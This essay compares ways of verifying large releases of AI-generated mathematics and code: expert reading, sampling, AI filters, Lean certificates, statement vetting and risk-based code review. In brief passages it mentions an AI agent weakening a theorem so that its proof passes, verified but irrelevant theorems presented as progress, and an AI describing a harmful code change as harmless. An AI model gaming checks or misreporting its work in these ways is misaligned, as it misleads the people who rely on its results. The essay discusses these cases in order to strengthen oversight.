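The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. The papers cover 372 of those problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of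 ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

People found errors quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics. Systematic checking has been slower, and in mid-November many of the papers with Lean code had still not been through all four of Buzzard's tests.

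The model also failed to solve about 3,600 problems. If it had produced a convincing but false proof for only 1 percent of these, and OpenAI had not noticed, 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or nearly a tenth. The 1 percent is hypothetical, but the example shows why a system that attempts thousands of problems needs a very reliable check on what it publishes.

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, it describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who organise groups to understand the results. DeMillo and Lipton object to the reported use of hand-picked experts to screen some manuscripts, because such reviewers know where a paper came from and what verdict the company expects. This is a good reason not to treat the experts'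 approval as independent refereeing, but it matters less if their job is to explain a result that a kernel has already checked.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has also had to adapt. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers each, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years. Reading each of them once, at ten hours a paper, would take one person more than eight working years. The videos shift some of the work of explaining papers to their authors. Like Tao's proposed talk,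 they test whether an author understands a paper but not whether it is correct.

In August, many AI-generated proofs on the website that collects Erdős's problems still had no expert to vouch for them. Tao adds that several submitters had said they were not qualified to vouch for the proofs themselves.

The volume of code has grown even faster, at least at Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, from a securities filing by the company, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reading a colleague's daily code took an engineer one hour in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours at the same speed.

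### How reading time grows

The table shows how long an expert would take to read some of the texts that mathematicians have recently had to deal with, assuming the expert reads 200 lines of Lean an hour and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Text | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | 17.4 million | 87,000 hours (43 working years) |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 65,000 hours (about 32 working years) |
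| Compact edition of the Riemann proof | 113,000 | 560 hours (14 weeks) |
| Definitions behind a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | Over 50 hours |
| Definitions behind Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups | 5,600 | 28 hours |
| Formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis | A few | A few minutes |

The assumed reading speed is probably too fast for a proof that nobody has explained, because understanding why a line is there is much harder than reading it. But at any speed, the time needed to read a proof grows at least in proportion to its length, while the theorem's formal statement stays the same length whether the proof takes a thousand lines or a billion.

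The last row leaves out the statement's underlying definitions, which people had already reviewed in Mathlib. According to Xena, Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture. The effort of vetting a statement therefore depends mostly on how many of its definitions people have already reviewed.

### Reading everything, or a sample

The simplest policy is for experts to read every paper. First Proof gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Its 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. Journal referees typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper. At ten hours each, reading all 722 of OpenAI's papers once would take 7,220 hours, or 3.6 working years.

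That is feasible for a single release. Seven hundred mathematicians could do it in a fortnight if each read one paper. It is much less feasible if several companies publish hundreds of papers every few months, because referees are mostly volunteers with research of their own. Ten hours may also be too few. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in formalization describe most of the release's informal write-ups as "impenetrable".

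Reading results has also become more expensive than discovering them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions in August would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. Having an expert spend ten hours reading each solution, at $100 an hour, would cost $10,000. The $2,000 excludes writing up and formalizing the solutions, but the comparison shows why producers can easily outpace readers.

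Reading a random sample takes less work. Suppose experts read 60 of the 722 papers and find no errors. If 5 percent of the papers were wrong, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. The experts could therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is not much above 5 percent, but about 36 papers could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. To reduce that limit to seven papers, they would have to read about 250.

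This calculation assumes that experts find every error in the papers they read. If they find only 60 percent, the limit for a sample of 60 rises to about 8 percent, or nearly 60 papers. A random sample of 60 would also have had a 77 percent chance of missing all three papers that OpenAI withdrew.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to validate individual papers, but it can reveal a lot about how reliable their source is. If experts find ten serious errors in 60 papers, nobody should rely on the other 662 without a further check. Sampling also works well for auditing other checking methods, such as an AI reviewer that has approved hundreds of papers.

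When papers depend on one another, experts can often do better than choosing at random which ones to check, because a single mistake can affect several papers. One mistake affected three of the withdrawn papers. Another paper in the same release answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A mathematician who wants to rely on the answer should probably check those two results first.

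### AI reviewers as a filter

AI reviewers could read every paper and pass the suspicious ones to experts. Tao suggests journals might use automatic filters to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as they now use plagiarism detectors. He doesn't think the filters can replace human referees.

There is some evidence that good filters find mistakes that other checks miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the OSVerify system reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

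OSVerify also reviewed an AI-assisted proof by Q. Tang that two ways of constructing a basis, or set of building blocks, give the same result. GPT-6 Pro wrote the first draft, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three times and found no errors, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the argument.

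Tang's case shows that counting favourable reviews can mislead. The models that wrote and reviewed the proof all came from OpenAI, so they may have tended to miss the same errors, and the three favourable reports added very little evidence that the proof was correct. The case is also encouraging, because a differently designed reviewer found the error without anyone recruiting a specialist. But these are case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors OSVerify misses or how often it raises false alarms.

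A filter's usefulness depends on both the share of flawed papers it catches and the share of sound papers it flags. Suppose that 36 of the 722 papers contain a serious error and that a filter flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound papers. It would flag 29 flawed papers and 69 sound ones, so experts would have 98 papers to read instead of 722, and the filter would usually identify the step to examine. Seven flawed papers would pass unread. If the filter flagged half of the sound papers, experts would have to read more than 370 papers to find the same 29 flawed papers, and they might soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

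### Machines check the proofs and people vet the statements

In a third mix, a kernel checks every proof, so people need to read only the formal statements and the definitions behind them. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, anyone checking the translation of OpenAI's August results has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

The method works only for results that someone has formalized. About 42 percent of the 372 problems had a complete Lean certificate in October, which left more than 200 without one. A problem may lack a certificate because its proof is wrong or just because the proof is difficult to formalize.

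People can also misjudge progress if they count certified theorems without reading them. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited a project to find faster ways to multiply large whole numbers, hosted on the collaborative platform Prove2Me. The project had ten missions, each with its own target theorem. The platform listed 88 percent of the project's 289 entries as proved, including the targets of five missions. Three of those five theorems established their claims in full, but the other two covered only particular numerical cases. The audit checked the theorems' statements but relied on the platform's record that the proofs had passed.

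In one session, an AI model working on one of the project's open problems produced 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but none of them brought the model any closer to proving the target. A report that said "21 theorems verified" would be accurate but would give the wrong impression of how much progress had been made.

Mickus and Petkevičius propose giving each theorem two scores from 0 to 4, one for how completely machines have checked the proof and one for how much credit it deserves once someone has compared the statement with the original claim. Their example is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for nonnegative a and b. An AI agent might weaken the theorem by assuming that both numbers are at least 1. A complete proof of the weaker version would score 3 for checking and 0 for credit. A reader who saw only the checking score would think that someone had proved the original inequality.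 A score of 4 requires review by Mathlib's maintainers.

AI systems can help compare statements, but current models make different kinds of mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of an alignment tool called LeanTrail in which models judged whether a project had formalized the results in a paper. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be formalized, 17.9 percent had only a weaker formal version. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4 percent of the results that people had correctly formalized.

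The cautious model is much more useful for this purpose. If 290 formal statements were all faithful, it would approve about 152 and leave 138 for people to read, which would save about half the work. If Gemini 3.8 Flash approved 290 statements, about 52 could be unfaithful, and people would have to read all 290 to find them. These rates may not hold for OpenAI's release, and a model that never approved an unfaithful statement in one test may still do so in another.

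AI reviewers can also test the statements they review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs its AI auditor to compare each Lean statement with the published paper, and suggests testing special cases of the definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. A person can check the result of such a test much more easily than a model's general assurance that two statements match.

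### Explaining what others will build on

In a fourth mix, experts also explain theorems. They would need to explain only the ones that others want to use, teach or extend. This mix is closest to what Tao wants from the later stages of his pipeline, though he would not publish the remaining theorems until someone could explain them.

One mathematician can begin this work without first checking the proofs. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searches 38 of OpenAI's 372 problem families for new lemmas, constructions and methods that people might reuse. Xie compiled no Lean code and does not certify the proofs, but the descriptions help readers understand what a paper does without reconstructing the whole argument. Covering a tenth of the release within the month is impressive, although surveying ideas takes much less work than explaining them fully.

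When results improve quickly, it can also be sensible to certify them immediately and have experts wait before explaining them. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the release cite it. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis appeared, which implies the same result. The earlier paper's methods may still be worth understanding, but a mathematician who began work in October only to explain why the theorem was true might now prefer to work on the stronger result.

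### Comparing the mixes

We compare the mixes on the same imaginary release of 722 papers, 36 of which contain one serious error each. An expert takes ten hours to read a paper and finds 60 percent of the errors. The AI filter flags 80 percent of the flawed papers and 10 percent of the sound ones, and experts confirm every real error it points out. Vetting a formal statement takes one hour, and every correct proof has a formal version.

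| Mix | Expert hours (per paper) | Flawed proofs caught | Flawed proofs missed | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 7,220 (10) | 22 | 14 | Read every proof |
| Experts read a random 60 papers | 600 (0.8) | 2 | 34 | Judge the source from the sample |
| AI filters, experts read what it flags | 980 (1.4) | 29 | 7 | Decide whether each warning is right |
| Machines check proofs, people vet statements | 722 (1) | 36 | 0, but some proofs may be of the wrong statement | Read statements and definitions |
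| The same, and people explain selected results | 722, plus time for explaining | 36 | The same | Also choose and explain what others will use |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, especially those about the filter and statements. One hour is enough for 200 lines of statement and definitions, but those for the classification of the finite simple groups would need 28 hours. The table also leaves out the cost of formalizing the papers, which OpenAI has not published for its release.

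Even so, formal checking copes better with longer proofs, whatever the exact numbers. If the papers became ten times longer, the first three mixes would need far more reading time or would miss more errors, while vetting the statements would take hardly any longer. Machine checking with human review of statements is therefore the only one of these mixes that can keep up when both the number and the length of proofs are growing quickly. Someone still has to vet each new statement, though, so ten times as many theorems would mean ten times as much vetting.

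The mixes also work well together. Experts could vet the statements in papers that have a formal proof and use an AI filter for the rest. They could read a random sample of the papers the filter approved to estimate how many errors it misses. They would also fully read the few unformalized papers on which a lot depends.

### How fast formalization is getting cheaper

Formalizing every paper looked impossible when it took a week per page, but AI systems have changed this in less than a year. Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Quanta Magazine reports that on 9 November the company's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours, nearly nine times faster. A faster run isn't necessarily cheaper, because a company can use more agents at once.

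Quality has improved too. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, announced in May, was "riddled with errors". Independent experts are satisfied with the large formalizations that Axiom Math announced in November, which include a huge algebraic geometry textbook and the classification of the finite simple groups. While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers.

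Mathematicians without much programming experience can now use AI to formalize their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that getting an AI system to formalize a paper in February was far from trivial and the code was extremely poor. But within a month, he and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers, and more than a dozen people in his field have since done the same. He estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough Lean to check that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly.

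This suggests that vetting can grow with the number of human authors, since each has the time and knowledge to check a few statements. Authors know what their theorems are supposed to mean, so they are well placed to notice a missing case. They may also see what they intended instead of what is in the code, so a second reader is still useful. Authors could not do this checking for OpenAI's release, because no mathematician had written the 722 papers, and someone else had to work out what each statement was supposed to mean.

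As formalization takes less work, expecting producers to do it before they publish becomes more reasonable. The producer already has the proof and the computers, whereas a volunteer referee has to start from nothing. Requiring this would have delayed more than half of the October release, but it might have caught the sign error before publication.

### The case against formalizing in haste

Avigad and colleagues support the aim of formalizing nearly all of mathematics, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They argue mainly that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. They give the example of Math Inc., which used AI to formalize Viazovska's results on sphere packing while a team of mathematicians was already formalizing them. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and continued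 with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

For the same reason, they expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. Buzzard welcomed the achievement but is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so Avigad and colleagues think the formal versions are valuable only for what people can do with them, such as finding generalizations or improving definitions.

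This argument is strong for known mathematics but weaker for a new result whose correctness is in doubt. A certificate can then be useful even if nobody keeps the code. Avigad and colleagues accept something like this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where they say the correctness signal "played a key role". They also warn that many of the informal and formal versions in the October release differ in subtle or significant ways. A certificate for a slightly different theorem may be enough for some purposes, but readers need to know about the difference.

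They go further and say that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none, because a hasty project could discourage good research and disrupt the practices that research depends on. They give no evidence of damage on that scale, but the risk is plausible, since a mathematician may struggle to get funding to carefully formalize a theorem that a company has already announced as formalized.

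### What Mathlib's reviewers can handle

Mathlib's human reviewers are hardest to replace when code is meant for reuse, because such code must do more than pass a kernel's check. Alpöge's archive alone was about seven times the size of Mathlib. At 200 lines an hour, the reviewers would need decades to read it, and they would still have to decide how it should fit with the rest of the library.

Mickus and Petkevičius use an inequality about √(ab) to show what fitting a theorem into a library involves. They first prove it from scratch in a few lines, which is enough for a kernel to accept it. Mathlib already contains a more general inequality about weighted averages, so for the library they rewrite the theorem as a short consequence of that result. They also adopt Mathlib's naming rules and run its automatic style checks. A person or an AI system can do most of this work, but Mickus and Petkevičius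 argue that maintainers have to judge whether a new theorem duplicates existing material or uses the wrong level of generality. The maintainers' review of their theorem was still pending.

A theorem that a kernel has checked can sit in a separate archive with its certificate, where anyone can cite it, and enter Mathlib only when people want to build on its methods. Reviewers could then prioritize definitions over proofs. Once they have approved the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, for example, anyone who uses those definitions to state a theorem can save 50 hours of reading.

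Taylor already works in roughly this way. When he only wants to check that a theorem is correct, he lets an AI system formalize it with little supervision, but he guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore how a proof works. He thinks people gain perhaps the deepest understanding from formalizing to Mathlib's standard, but this takes much more of their time.

### Sorting program changes by possible harm

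Programmers cannot apply the same mix to every change, because many changes have no specification worth proving. They can sort changes by how much harm a fault would do and how easily someone could undo it:

| Possible harm | Example | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | The colours in an internal chart | Automatic tests, AI review, and human reading of a random sample |
| Moderate, or affecting many users | A new way of ranking search results | The same, plus human review of each change and a gradual release |
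| Severe or hard to undo | Access rules, payments, or code that deletes records | Proofs of the most important properties, and careful human reading of the specification and the code |

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week, of which 900 could do little harm, 90 moderate harm and 10 severe harm. Reading every change for half an hour would take 500 hours. The team could instead spend four hours on each of the 10 most dangerous changes, half an hour on each of the 90 moderate ones, and half an hour each on 5 percent of the rest. That would take about 108 hours, and the most dangerous changes would get eight times as much review time.

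The main difficulty is sorting the changes correctly. The number of lines is a poor guide, because a one-line change can do enormous damage. The AI system that wrote a change may also describe it as harmless when it is not. It is safer to sort changes by what the code can affect. For example, if the code for a chart has permission to read sales figures but not to alter them, the chart can still mislead people, but the code cannot delete a record, however it is written.

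Programmers can reduce the amount of code that needs careful review by isolating the code that can do the most harm. For example, if they keep payments in a small separate program and strictly limit what other programs may ask it to do, most changes elsewhere cannot send money to the wrong account. This depends on the limits working, so the code that enforces them is among the most dangerous to get wrong and is often a good candidate for a full proof.
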